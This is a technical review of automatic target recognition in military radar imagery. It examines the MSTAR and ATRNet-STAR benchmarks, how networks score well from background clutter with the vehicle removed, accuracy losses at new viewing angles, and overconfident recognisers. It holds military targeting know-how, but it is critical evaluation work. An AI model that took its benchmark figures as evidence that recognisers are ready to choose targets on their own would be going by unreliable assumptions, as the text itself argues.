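The programme also collected radar images of real vehicles, and the Air Force released some of them. The standard public set contains ten vehicles: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2 armoured vehicles, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun, a ZIL-131 lorry and a D7 bulldozer. In 1998, Timothy Ross and colleagues proposed standard experiments so that researchers could compare results. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) follows the usual division of tests into standard operating conditions, which use all ten vehicles in conditions close to those in training, and extended operating conditions, which deliberately differ from training in some way.

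In the standard test, researchers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on images taken at 15°. This small change lengthens shadows on flat ground by only about 14%. Deep networks now score about 99% on this test, as Shaya notes, though the background around the vehicles helps them.

The extended tests are harder than the standard test in some ways and easier in others. In the most cited one, which *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) describes, researchers train on the 2S1, BRDM-2 and ZSU-23/4 at 17° and test on the same three vehicles at 30° and 45°. With only three possible answers, a guess is right a third of the time, against a tenth in the standard test, so the scores are not directly comparable. Other extended tests add noise, hide parts of the vehicle, lower the resolution or use a different variant.

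Every image in these tests shows a vehicle type that was in the training data. A system can therefore get a perfect score even if it cannot detect that a vehicle belongs to none of those types. On a road with civilian traffic, detecting this may matter more than telling a T-62 from a T-72.

### How performance fell under harder conditions

The Advisory Board's 2005 report gives results from a broader test, in which independent evaluators tried several developers' recognisers on radar images that the developers had not seen. The images had a resolution of 0.3 metres and showed 12 types of military target and 15 other vehicles. They covered three depression angles, several backgrounds and different individual vehicles. Some vehicles were partly hidden or had their turrets, doors or hatches moved.

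| | Threshold set to detect 90% of targets | Threshold set to detect 50% of targets |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from clutter, per square kilometre | 1 | 0.02 |
| Detected targets assigned to the correct type | 85% | 95% |
| Non-targets reported as targets | 50% | 10% |

The recognisers sorted familiar targets fairly well under these conditions. Their 15% error rate is much worse than the 1% that networks now achieve on the standard test, but newer algorithms and a different set of vehicles also explain part of the difference. The recognisers did far worse with unfamiliar vehicles. At the more sensitive setting, they reported 90% of similar-sized non-targets as targets and gave each one the name of a type from training. In an area with ten tanks and 100 lorries of similar size, such a system would report about nine of the tanks and 90 of the lorries as targets. The board noted that most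 developers did not test for this problem.

Even the false alarms from empty ground had a large cost. The board analysed a single aircraft that must interrupt its search to check each detection. If it can scan $A$ square kilometres an hour, raises $\varphi$ false alarms per square kilometre and needs $T$ hours to check each one, the area it actually covers in an hour is

$$A_{\text{actual}}=\frac{A}{1+A\varphi T}$$

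The board used an illustrative value of 4,000 square kilometres an hour for $A$. With one false alarm per square kilometre and one minute per check, the aircraft covers about 59 square kilometres an hour. With 0.02 false alarms per square kilometre, it covers about 1,714. If targets are equally dense everywhere, the second setting would find about 16 times as many targets per hour as the first, even though it misses half of the targets in the area it covers and the first misses a tenth.

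### The verdicts of 2005 and 2011

The board concluded that no "silver bullet" would greatly improve recognition in the near term. It wanted recognisers to assist pilots and image analysts, not replace their judgement, and did not consider the technology ready to choose targets for weapons on its own. It thought recognition could guide a weapon in the last part of its flight, after a person had chosen the target and narrowed the search to a small area. The few successful systems it found, including Tomahawk's scene matching and the radar of the Apache Longbow helicopter, had narrow tasks and had been improved repeatedly.

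A target library can depend closely on the equipment that produced it. In one of the board's examples, a programme collected target images at great expense during development, then changed the sensor before production. The recogniser performed worse with the new sensor, although the targets were the same. The board found that programmes often failed to budget for keeping their libraries up to date.

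This quick study was based on nine days of briefings. Its chairman worked for the defence company Raytheon, and other members came from contractors and research organisations, so the panel had little reason to be unfair to the technology. It praised the Air Force's research and recommended more investment. The measured results are stronger evidence than the briefings because independent evaluators produced them using images the developers could not tune their systems to.

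Six years later, James Ratches of the US Army Research Laboratory reached a similar conclusion about recognition from the ground, mostly with thermal cameras. His *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011) called performance "largely deficient compared to the requirements". Aided recognition could cut the time soldiers needed to find targets by about a factor of ten, and it was useful in scenes with little clutter. With more clutter, it could raise so many false alarms that operators would switch it off. False alarms could also be dangerous, because a tank that fires at a rock reveals its position.

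Ratches thought that fully automatic recognition might prove unattainable, or at best take a long time. He based this mostly on systems that compared shapes with templates or stored models, unlike the deep networks that followed. He also acknowledged that the detailed evidence was classified, so outsiders cannot check it. Even so, the causes he listed are still cited. Yu (2022), in *Automatic Target Recognition from an Engineering Perspective*, names uncertain targets, complex surroundings and increasingly active opponents as the main obstacles.

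### Why fair tests are hard

Developers and buyers often disagree about whether a test is fair. In *Definitions and Performance Measures*, Schachter argues that perfect fairness is impossible. One competitor may have built the sensor and know its quirks, another may have influenced the choice of test site, and a third may have had more money and time to prepare. An organisation that has taken the same test several times also has an advantage. In Schachter's example of a typical unfair test, the developers receive night images for training and the evaluators then test with day images.

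Whether a test should include surprise conditions depends on its purpose. When a test compares two companies' products, both companies need the same information about the conditions, and a surprise change from night to day may reward luck. An army that wants to know how a product will cope with surprises needs to test it in some conditions that nobody prepared for. If every test condition also appeared in the training images, the test can treat all the competitors equally and still predict little about how their products will perform on the battlefield.

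Scoring the results is also hard. Even with position data from the vehicles, a person usually has to decide which pixels belong to a target, so Schachter prefers to call the reference labels "expert opinion" rather than truth. Verifying a very low false-alarm rate also requires an enormous test area. For a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre, evaluators would have to identify every vehicle in an area nearly the size of Connecticut, where a detector that just met the requirement would raise roughly 14 false alarms.

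Ratches hoped that evaluators could use a reliable measure of clutter to rate how difficult a scene was. Schachter doubts that such a measure can be independent of the recogniser. Clutter is difficult when a system mistakes it for targets, and a system that uses different features may make few such mistakes on the same scene. A program that measured clutter perfectly would have to separate it from targets, which is the problem the recogniser is meant to solve.

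Independent testing solves part of this problem, but someone must still choose which conditions to include. Ross and Mossing (1999) reported that the MSTAR programme had developed a more mature understanding of independence in evaluation. The Advisory Board later recommended a permanent centre, like the one that already tested inertial navigation systems, to certify recognisers before the Air Force bought them. Such a centre can keep its images secret and its scoring consistent.

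### Did physical models escape the problem?

Physical models do remove one weakness of exemplars. A designer with a good model of a T-72 can predict roughly how its radar image will change when the turret is at 30°, without having an image of it in that position, because the laws of reflection and geometry apply even at angles where nobody has collected data. There is no comparable reason to expect a template or a trained network to be right at those angles.

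But a model contains only what its designers put into it. If they leave out the fuel drums, it predicts a tank without drums at every angle. Dudgeon notes that radar images also contain speckle, a grainy pattern that can change when the viewing angle shifts by a few degrees, and that a badly calibrated radar changes the brightness of the whole image. The designers must account for both, or the prediction will match the image poorly even if the tank's shape is correct.

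Unfamiliar vehicles are a harder problem. Designers can model a T-72 because they know they are looking for one, but they may not know which farm machines, lorries and allied vehicles will be nearby. Dudgeon notes that designers may lack both the knowledge to model such objects and the images to store them as exemplars. A model-based system can reject an object that fits none of its predictions, but designers again have to set the threshold for a good enough fit from experience with real non-targets. The board judged that training examples of non-target vehicles, measured or synthetic, were the surest way to reduce these errors.

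Backgrounds cause similar trouble. Ratches describes an experiment that ran a recogniser on real and simulated infrared images. It detected similar shares of the targets in both, so engineers who checked only the detection rate would have thought the simulation was accurate. But the false-alarm rates were very different, probably because the simulated backgrounds did not contain the same confusing objects and textures as real ones.

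Dudgeon and Lacoss warned in 1993 that designers can judge the realism of synthetic images only by comparing them with real ones. Simulation therefore reduces the number of real images that someone must collect, but those images still need to be varied. Some omissions now occur in the model instead of the image library. These are easier to notice than gaps in a collection of thousands of images, because engineers can read the model's list of parts and see that the drums are missing, although only if they think to check for them.

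Model-based recognition did not replace exemplars in practice. In 2005 the board found that templates were still the most common kind of stored target description. For more than 25 years, researchers have known MSTAR mainly for its public images, which they use to train and test systems that learn from examples. Physical models now often supply those examples. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), for instance, describes a way to train networks on synthetic radar images so that the networks work better on measured ones. The method also reduced the loss of accuracy when the depression angle changed from 17° to 30° and the test used a different individual T-72.

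## The MSTAR benchmark: high scores with the vehicle removed

Networks can identify the vehicle in most MSTAR images from the surrounding grass alone, with the vehicle itself blanked out. Researchers have long used the standard MSTAR test to decide which recognisers are better, so this result casts doubt on a good part of the published record.

Radar engineers have known about the problem since 2004, when Schumacher and Rosenbach compared results on MSTAR with results on images from the British company QinetiQ. Schumacher and Schiller studied it again in 2005. According to Shaya, the two studies showed that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter shared by the training and test images, and the researchers warned against expecting similar scores in real conditions.

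Grass has no natural connection with any type of vehicle, so the link must come from how the programme collected its images. Perhaps each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground for both its training and its test images. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the public images come from one location. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds that even on flat grassland the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echo. The collection details that would settle the cause are not public. Vehicle type and clutter go together throughout the collection, much as shape and brightness did in the two-cue example.

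### Measuring the clutter's contribution

Shaya summarises two studies from 2018. In one, Heiligers and Huizing made saliency maps, or heatmaps, for a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. In the other, Zhou, Wang, Bai and Hui trained a network on clutter alone, and it scored over 40%.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a network trained on whole MSTAR chips by blacking out parts of the test images. They used an existing set of outlines to identify which pixels belonged to the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter.

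| Regions left visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. But the network had not been trained on images with black holes in them, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar images rather than the lost information. The results for individual vehicle types also suggest this. With only clutter visible, the network correctly classified about 97% of the ZIL-131 lorries and none of the T-72 tanks. Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may have answered "ZIL-131" whenever it was unsure. It would then get nearly every lorry right without recognising anything.

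They also suggest that part of the clutter's influence may come from the vehicle itself. Radar pulses can bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, which puts some information about the vehicle's height into the pixels around it.

Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) came to the opposite conclusion from Heiligers and Huizing. They used the same kind of heatmap, along with two other explanation methods, and reported that their MSTAR network classified by the vehicle only, not the clutter. Both findings could be right, since two networks can learn different cues from the same images. A heatmap describes one trained network, so a heatmap that shows no reliance on clutter is weak evidence about the next network trained on the same images.

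Li and colleagues wanted a single number for each region's contribution, and took it from game theory. The Shapley value is a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the vehicle or target ($T$), its shadow ($S$) and the clutter ($C$), and the winnings $v$ are the network's score for the correct answer when only some of the regions are visible. One adds the regions in every possible order and records how much the score rises when the clutter arrives. The average rise is

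$$\phi_C=\tfrac13\big[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(TC)-v(T)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(SC)-v(S)\big]+\tfrac13\big[v(TSC)-v(TS)\big]$$

Three regions can be added in six orders. The clutter comes first in two of them and last in two, so the terms for those positions each have a weight of one third.

If a completely blank image is assumed to score 10%, the rate for guessing, the figures of Belloni and colleagues give the clutter a value of 13/3 + 31/6 + 11/6 + 65/3 = 33 points. The same calculation gives the vehicle 41.5 points and the shadow 13.5. The three values add up to the 88 points between 10% and 98%, and the clutter's share is about 38%.

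Li and colleagues used the network's raw internal score instead of its accuracy, and filled the hidden regions with faint random noise instead of black. Across eight networks that scored between 93% and 98% on the test images, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. In the network with the highest test score, a small version of the modern ConvNeXt design, the clutter contributed 50% and the vehicle 27%. In a much smaller network, A-ConvNet, the clutter's share rose early in training, and for the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, the vehicle's pixels counted against the right answer.

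Li and colleagues also identified one of the cues, the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it. A vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a ratio of about 12 decibels. In MSTAR the ratio differs between vehicle types, but for each type it is similar in the training and test images. Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter at random so that every type had ratios between 11 and 14 decibels. The clutter's share fell, which confirms that the ratio was part of the shortcut. The share stayed considerable in the larger networks, apparently because rescaling does not change the texture of the grass.

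### Training without the vehicle

None of this shows how far a network could get on the clutter if it had nothing else. For that, someone has to train it on images without vehicles, as Zhou, Wang, Bai and Hui did. Shaya repeated the experiment with a stronger network and more controls, and extended it to newer data. The network was ConvNeXt-Small, which had already learned from ordinary photographs. Shaya trained and tested a separate copy on each of four kinds of input:

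- the full chip of 128 by 128 pixels;
- the background only, with a square around the vehicle set to zero;
- the vehicle square only, with everything outside it set to zero;
- the position of the mask only, as a map of hidden and visible pixels with no radar data at all.

Each copy saw the same kind of masking in training and testing, so the black areas were not new to it at test time. Within a given test, the square was the same size for every vehicle, so its size could not reveal whether it hid a lorry or a small car. Shaya adjusted each image's contrast using only the visible pixels, because otherwise a bright hidden vehicle would have made the visible ground look darker. The mask-position input tests whether the square's location reveals the type of vehicle, as it would if one type tended to stand left of centre.

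Shaya ran everything three times with different random seeds, used part of the training set to decide which version of the network to keep, and used each test set once. The table gives the averages. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.3 percentage points.

| Test | Full chip | Background only | Vehicle square only | Mask position only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | (vehicles centred) | 10% |
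| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% on MSTAR came from a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide, around a hole of 96 by 96 pixels. With a hole of 64 by 64 pixels, the network scored hardly more, 74.9%. Echoes that had bounced off the vehicle are unlikely to explain much of this, because they should mostly lie close to it. Overall brightness doesn't explain it either, because the contrast adjustment largely removes it, so the remaining explanation is the pattern of the grass. A small network not previously trained on photographs scored 61.8% on the 16-pixel frame and 39.9% on a frame 8 pixels wide.

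A network can therefore score high on MSTAR from the vehicle alone or with the vehicle removed. The square that gave 98.5% was 64 pixels wide and fits inside the 96-pixel hole, so the networks behind the two scores had no input pixels in common. Yet on average, at least 71.8% of the test images must have been classified correctly by both networks (98.5 + 73.3 − 100 = 71.8). For those images, a correct answer on the full chip is no evidence of which region the network used. The 26-point difference between 99.1% and 73.3% also doesn't measure the vehicle's contribution, because the two sources of information overlap.

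The label "vehicle only" is not quite accurate. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) puts the MSTAR vehicles at roughly 40 by 40 pixels, so about 60% of the 64-pixel square is shadow and nearby ground. Heiligers and Huizing provide stronger evidence that the vehicle suffices, because they cut along its outline and still obtained 97.2%.

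### A newer benchmark with the same shortcut

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR, which they criticised for the "pseudo-correlation between target and background" that comes from clean, flat grass. Over a project of nearly two years, they used a drone to record 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and lorries, in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on bare soil and on a sandstone site. The vehicles stand off-centre in their chips.

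Shaya's network still classified 63.3% of the images correctly among 40 types after the vehicle was removed, 25 times the rate for guessing. The mask's position explains very little of this accuracy.

The likely reason is that the standard test randomly assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing, so all five scenes appear in both sets. The radar also recorded each view in four polarisations, which are combinations of the orientation of the outgoing and returning waves, and each polarisation became a separate image. If the random division treated every image independently, the chance that the other three images of a test image's view also landed in the test set is 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 97% of the test images would then have a counterpart in the training set that shows the same vehicle on the same ground from the same pass. Varied scenery does not prevent this. Shuffling the finished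 images does not remove the ground from them, just as it would not remove the bubbles from Dietterich's insect photographs.

### What happens in new scenes

ATRNet-STAR also has an official test in which networks train on the sandstone and bare-soil scenes and are tested on the city, factory and woodland scenes. In Shaya's experiment, full-chip accuracy fell from 96.8% on held-out images of the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. The network trained on background alone fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, hardly better than the 5.2% for the mask's position, so what it had learned about the ground carried over very little.

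In the new scenes, the network that saw only the vehicle square scored 30.8%, compared with 22.8% for the network that saw the full chip. The vehicle-only network had less information, so the extra pixels were leading the full-chip network to wrong answers. The vehicle-only network did better in all three scenes, though by only about four points in the woodland.

Liu and colleagues had suspected that background interference caused the poor results on this test. Shaya's results confirm that the background does harm, but hiding it recovered only 8 of the 74 points that the full-chip network lost. The network that saw only the vehicle square still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%, so something besides the hidden background must account for that drop. Part of it may be ground that the mask left in view, since the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's bounding box only 45. Liu and colleagues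 also point out that trees and buildings hide parts of a vehicle or cast radar shadows on it, and that echoes from tall objects nearby can land on top of it in the image. Blanking the surroundings does not undo these effects.

### Pretraining on radar images

ConvNeXt had learned from photographs before it saw any radar data. A network that had first learned from radar images might pay more attention to vehicles. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network that others can adapt to particular tasks. Its developers first trained it on about 180,000 SAR images without using labels, by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in. *SARATR-X* (2024) reports that, with five labelled examples per class, adding SAR images to the pretraining raised the score of the same network design from 53.0% to 71.5%, and the developers' full method reached 76.5%.

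Shaya adapted SARATR-X to both benchmarks and repeated the masking. On full chips it did as well as ConvNeXt, scoring 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on the same-scene test of ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle hidden, it outscored ConvNeXt 79.2% to 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% to 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR, and it scored higher in every run. In new scenes it scored 16.8% on full chips and 26.1% on the vehicle square.

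Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does, and suggests a reason that nobody has tested. Most of a radar image is ground, so a network trained to fill in missing parts may learn ground texture well. That texture distinguishes the vehicles within one collection but not outside it.

The conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the measurement. A higher score on background-only images shows that SARATR-X can extract more from the clutter when it has nothing else, but not how much it uses the clutter when the vehicle is visible. The new-scene results test that more directly. Hiding the background there raised SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, a small difference. The experiment does show that pretraining on radar images does not by itself remove the shortcut.

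Other limits apply to the whole study. Shaya tested one main network and one foundation model, each with one training recipe, and their ranking on new scenes was the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. Repeating the training with three seeds shows how much chance in training affects the result, but not whether another collection of images would give the same figures. Shaya also capped the training images for the same-scene test at 800 per vehicle type, which is probably why ConvNeXt scored 90.8% there rather than the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues reported. The images contained only the strength of each echo. Radar also records the echo's phase, the position of the returning wave in its cycle, and networks that use phase may behave differently. These limits don't threaten the finding on MSTAR, which several groups had already reached by other means, but a second team has yet to check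 the results on ATRNet-STAR and SARATR-X.

### Attempted repairs

The most direct fix is to cut the vehicle out from its background before recognition. Heiligers and Huizing did this and lost less than half a point on MSTAR. But a fielded system would have to find the outline by itself in every new image, and Dong and colleagues warn that this is complicated and can cut away details of the vehicle. Many researchers crop to a fixed square instead. According to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, the size of the square varies between papers, and it can still include enough ground to raise the score.

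HDANet, from the laboratory of Liu and colleagues, uses outlines only during training, when the network has to mark the vehicle's pixels as well as name the vehicle. It scored 33.6% in the new scenes of ATRNet-STAR, the best of the ten methods tested there and about three points more than Shaya got with an unmodified network by blanking the background.

A different approach keeps the background but breaks its correlation with the vehicle. As Shaya recounts, Geng and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on MSTAR dropped to 50–60% when they swapped the clutter in the test images, and they also swapped clutter to create extra training images. Peng and colleagues (2023) trained a network to describe a vehicle the same way whatever clutter surrounded it. Like Dietterich's randomising, swapping doesn't require anyone to know which cue to remove. However, it cannot easily reproduce a tree that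 hides half a lorry, and both groups worked only with MSTAR.

Dong and colleagues borrowed their repair from causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate causes from mere correlations. Their method, the causal interventional regulariser, adds a second network alongside the recogniser:

1. The recogniser turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Some reflect the vehicle and some the ground.
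2. The second network looks at the same image and gives each feature a weight. The hope is that features of the vehicle receive large weights and features of the ground small ones.
3. A classifier names the vehicle twice, from the original features and from the weighted ones.
4. Training reduces the errors of both answers together.

The quantity that training minimises is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{n}L^{t}_{\text{cr}}$$

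where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the penalty for wrong answers from the original features, each $L^{t}_{\text{cr}}$ is the penalty for wrong answers from one set of weighted features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The best value in their trials was 0.1.

On MSTAR, the method improved the scores of a standard network called VGG16 from 92.8% to 98.6% on the standard test, from 96.4% to 98.4% when the depression angle changed to 30°, and from 90.9% to 94.0% on T-72 tanks other than the one it had trained on. These gains are useful, but they are poor evidence that the method removes the influence of the background. The formula doesn't specify which features belong to the ground. The second network learns its weights from the same images and labels as the recogniser, and the ground in those images is a good guide to the label, so features of the grass could earn large weights too. Because clutter also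 helps on the MSTAR test, a network that stopped using it might well lose a point or two. Dong and colleagues did not test the method on a new scene or on images with different clutter, where a network that ignored the background would have had an advantage.

### Twenty-five years with the same images

Overfitting usually means that a network has adapted to chance features of its training images. A whole field can also overfit to its benchmark. Researchers try many designs and publish the ones that score best, and others build on those. Over the years, the test images influence which designs researchers keep, even though no network is trained on them.

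This selects partly for luck. Shaya's MSTAR test set has 3,203 images, so a network with 99% accuracy gets about 32 of them wrong. Suppose that 50 teams each build a network whose true accuracy is 99%, and that their errors are independent. Chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 0.18 points, and the best of the 50 will typically score about 99.4%. That score would look like an advance, but the gain over 99% is only about 13 images. Testing the networks on new images from the same flights would expose this kind of luck.

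Fresh images from the same flights would not expose the clutter. A method that makes better use of the grass really is better at MSTAR and would stay better on any number of new chips from the same fields. Selection by benchmark score therefore favours it, without anyone intending to build a recogniser of grass. The ten methods that Liu and colleagues tested suggest how far such a selection can go wrong. Six of them were:

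| Method | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 19.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% |
| ResNet34 | 91.7% | 18.0% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 33.6% |
| LDSF | 88.2% | 29.7% |
| MS-CVNet | 80.9% | 26.1% |

The three best methods in new scenes, HDANet, LDSF and MS-CVNet, ranked fifth, seventh and ninth out of ten in familiar ones, so a researcher choosing by familiar-scene scores would have rejected all three. LDSF and MS-CVNet use the phase of the echoes, which seems to help separate vehicles from clutter. HDANet and LDSF come from the laboratory that ran the comparison, so it would be useful for another laboratory to repeat it. Favouritism is an unlikely explanation, though, because SARATR-X comes from the same laboratory and scored low.

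MSTAR's long use has also made its scores hard to compare. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones, and noted that researchers know all the test images in advance. Liu and colleagues found that over half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR. They explain that the set is balanced, covers many viewing angles and includes the phase data that many other collections lack. *SAR-GTR* (2025) nevertheless calls MSTAR insufficient for judging current algorithms, many of which have already peaked on it, and uses the newer ATRNet-STAR. Shaya's results show that newer images do not help much if the test again divides them at random.

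### Which controls to report

Shaya recommends that every paper report the background-only score, the vehicle-only score and the mask size alongside the usual score, plus the mask-position score where vehicles are off-centre. This takes two or three extra training runs. The background-only score is especially useful because it detects any giveaway outside the mask, including ones nobody has thought of.

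Each of these scores comes from a new network trained on masked chips, so they describe the images more than any particular recogniser. Testing whether a finished recogniser depends on the background means changing the background in the test images without retraining the recogniser. Real clutter from another place is a better replacement than a black square, for the same reason that the results of Belloni and colleagues are hard to interpret. This test is most necessary for a paper that claims to have removed background bias, which also needs a score on scenes that were absent from training.

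Background controls cannot detect a shortcut on the vehicle itself. In eight of MSTAR's ten classes, every training and test image shows the same individual vehicle. A network could learn the dents and fittings of one T-62 and score perfectly without being able to recognise another. The tests by Dong and colleagues on unfamiliar T-72 tanks give an idea of the risk. VGG16, choosing among only four vehicle types, recognised one of these tanks 95.6% of the time and another only 79.7%. Their regulariser raised the lower figure by only half a percentage point.

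## New viewing angles and confident errors

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. The program had performed well when a sensor gave it oblique views of one surface-to-surface missile. Testers then used another sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", although it reported 90% confidence in its answers. He attributed the errors to the training data rather than the algorithm.

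The name of the program and the number of test images are not public. The number matters because five correct answers out of 20, for example, would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) relayed Defense One's story in its news digest, so it is not an independent source. The sensor, the number of missiles and the viewing angle all changed together. Simpson's account does not separate their effects, so measuring the effect of the angle alone takes a controlled experiment.

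### What an angle gap costs

Shaya ran such an experiment on ATRNet-STAR, the newer benchmark of 40 civilian vehicle types, which has images from depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Shaya trained the ConvNeXt network on every combination of one, two or three of these angles, 14 in all, and tested it on the angles left out. Each training set had 230 images per vehicle type, divided equally among its angles, so adding an angle never added data. The table gives the accuracy after training at a single angle. The figures in brackets are for held-out images from the training angle, and guessing would score 2.5%.

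| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

Across all the selections, accuracy averaged about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. These averages support Shaya's conclusion that the size of this gap largely determines accuracy, but its position also matters a good deal. A network trained at 45° did better at 15°, which is 30° away, than at 60°, which is 15° away.

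Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that shadows, layover and the brightest parts of the vehicle all change fastest at steep angles. Layover is the displacement of tall parts towards the radar. On flat ground, an object of height $h$ seen at a depression angle $\theta$ has

$$\text{shadow length}=\frac{h}{\tan\theta}\qquad\qquad \text{layover}=h\tan\theta$$

The shadow of a post 2 metres high shrinks by 4 metres between 15° and 30° but by only 0.8 metres between 45° and 60°. Shadows therefore change fastest at shallow angles and cannot explain why 60° was so hard. Layover is a better explanation, since it grows by 0.6 metres between 15° and 30° and by 1.5 metres between 45° and 60°.

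Training at more angles did not help. At a gap of 15°, the average score was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. For tests at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, and training at both 30° and 60° gave 71.3%. Adding 15° images to the 30° images lowered the score to 63.9%, because the total was fixed and half the images now came from a less useful angle. A collector who can add images without giving up others should still do so, since the experiment only tested a fixed total of 230 images per vehicle. Within that limit, images close to the angle of use helped more than a variety of angles.

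More training images from the old angle help less as the new angle moves further from it. In ATRNet-STAR's official angle test, ConvNeXt trained on more than twice as many images as in Shaya's test, all from 15°, and scored 63% at 30°, 45% at 45° and 21% at 60°. Shaya's figures for the same angles were 55%, 41% and 22%, so the extra images did not help at 60°.

Accuracy seems to fall less on MSTAR, the older benchmark, but its tests at 30° and 45° include only three vehicle types, which makes guessing correctly far easier. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* found that methods trained at 17° averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30° and 76.32% at 45°.

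### When only some vehicles are missing

In a real reference library, an angle is usually missing for only a few vehicles, perhaps because the programme could borrow them for only a day. Shaya imitated this by choosing two angles and withholding the second from ten of the 40 vehicle types during training. The other 30 types had 115 images at each angle, and the ten had all 230 at the first. Shaya repeated the training with a different ten each time, until the second angle had been withheld from every type once, and tested at that angle.

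| | 30° for all types, tested at 45° | 15° for all types, tested at 45° | 15° for all types, tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | 71.0% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 have them | 68.6% | 28.7% | 9.0% |
| Accuracy on the 30 types with images | 85.6% | 81.1% | 68.6% |
| Images of missing types given the name of one of the 30 | 26.4% | 68.7% | 89.5% |

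The network identified the missing vehicles less accurately than when the library had no images of any vehicle from that angle. At the 45° gap, accuracy on these vehicles fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and the network labeled 89.5% of their images as a vehicle that did have images from that angle. Random guessing would have done so 75% of the time.

The likely mechanism is that the look of the angle becomes a cue to the class. Every training image from 60° showed one of the 30 types, so a network that can recognise a steep view, for instance from its short shadows, can use that to rule out the other ten. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. If $\theta$ is the viewing angle, the probability of class $c$ for an image $s$ is

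$$P(c\mid s,\theta)=\frac{p(s\mid c,\theta)\,P(c\mid\theta)}{\sum_k p(s\mid k,\theta)\,P(k\mid\theta)}$$

In this training set, $P(c\mid 60^\circ)$ is zero for each of the ten missing types, so the probability of a missing type given a 60° image is also zero, however much the image looks like one. The network's exclusion of these vehicles is correct by the standard of its training data, just as relying on brightness would be correct for a network trained on noon photographs of tanks.

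Shaya inferred this mechanism from the pattern of errors and did not test it separately. The same pattern could have a simpler cause, because a van seen from 60° may look more like a lorry at 60° than like the same van at 15°. Matching against a library of templates would produce that error too. Under either explanation, the effect should be weak when the two angles give similar images, and it was weak at the 15° gap.

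Overall accuracy can make the incomplete library look successful. If all 40 types are equally common at 60°, overall accuracy at that angle is 0.75 × 68.6 + 0.25 × 9.0, or about 54%, compared with 22% when no type has images from that angle. A test that used only the 30 covered types would give 69%. An analyst could not tell from the 54% or the 69% that the system recognises the other ten types only 9% of the time.

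Shaya calls these errors confident, but the published results give only the names the network output, not its confidence in them. The network also could not output "unknown". Simpson's test, by contrast, has a confidence figure but no controlled design.

### Ninety per cent confident and a quarter right

Suppose Simpson's program made 100 identifications, each with 90% confidence. If it were well calibrated, about 10 would be wrong. At 25% accuracy, 75 would be wrong, so an operator who believed the stated confidence would see seven and a half times as many errors as expected.

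A common measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error. *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages* (2022) describes how to calculate it: sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, and average the difference between accuracy and confidence over the groups,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

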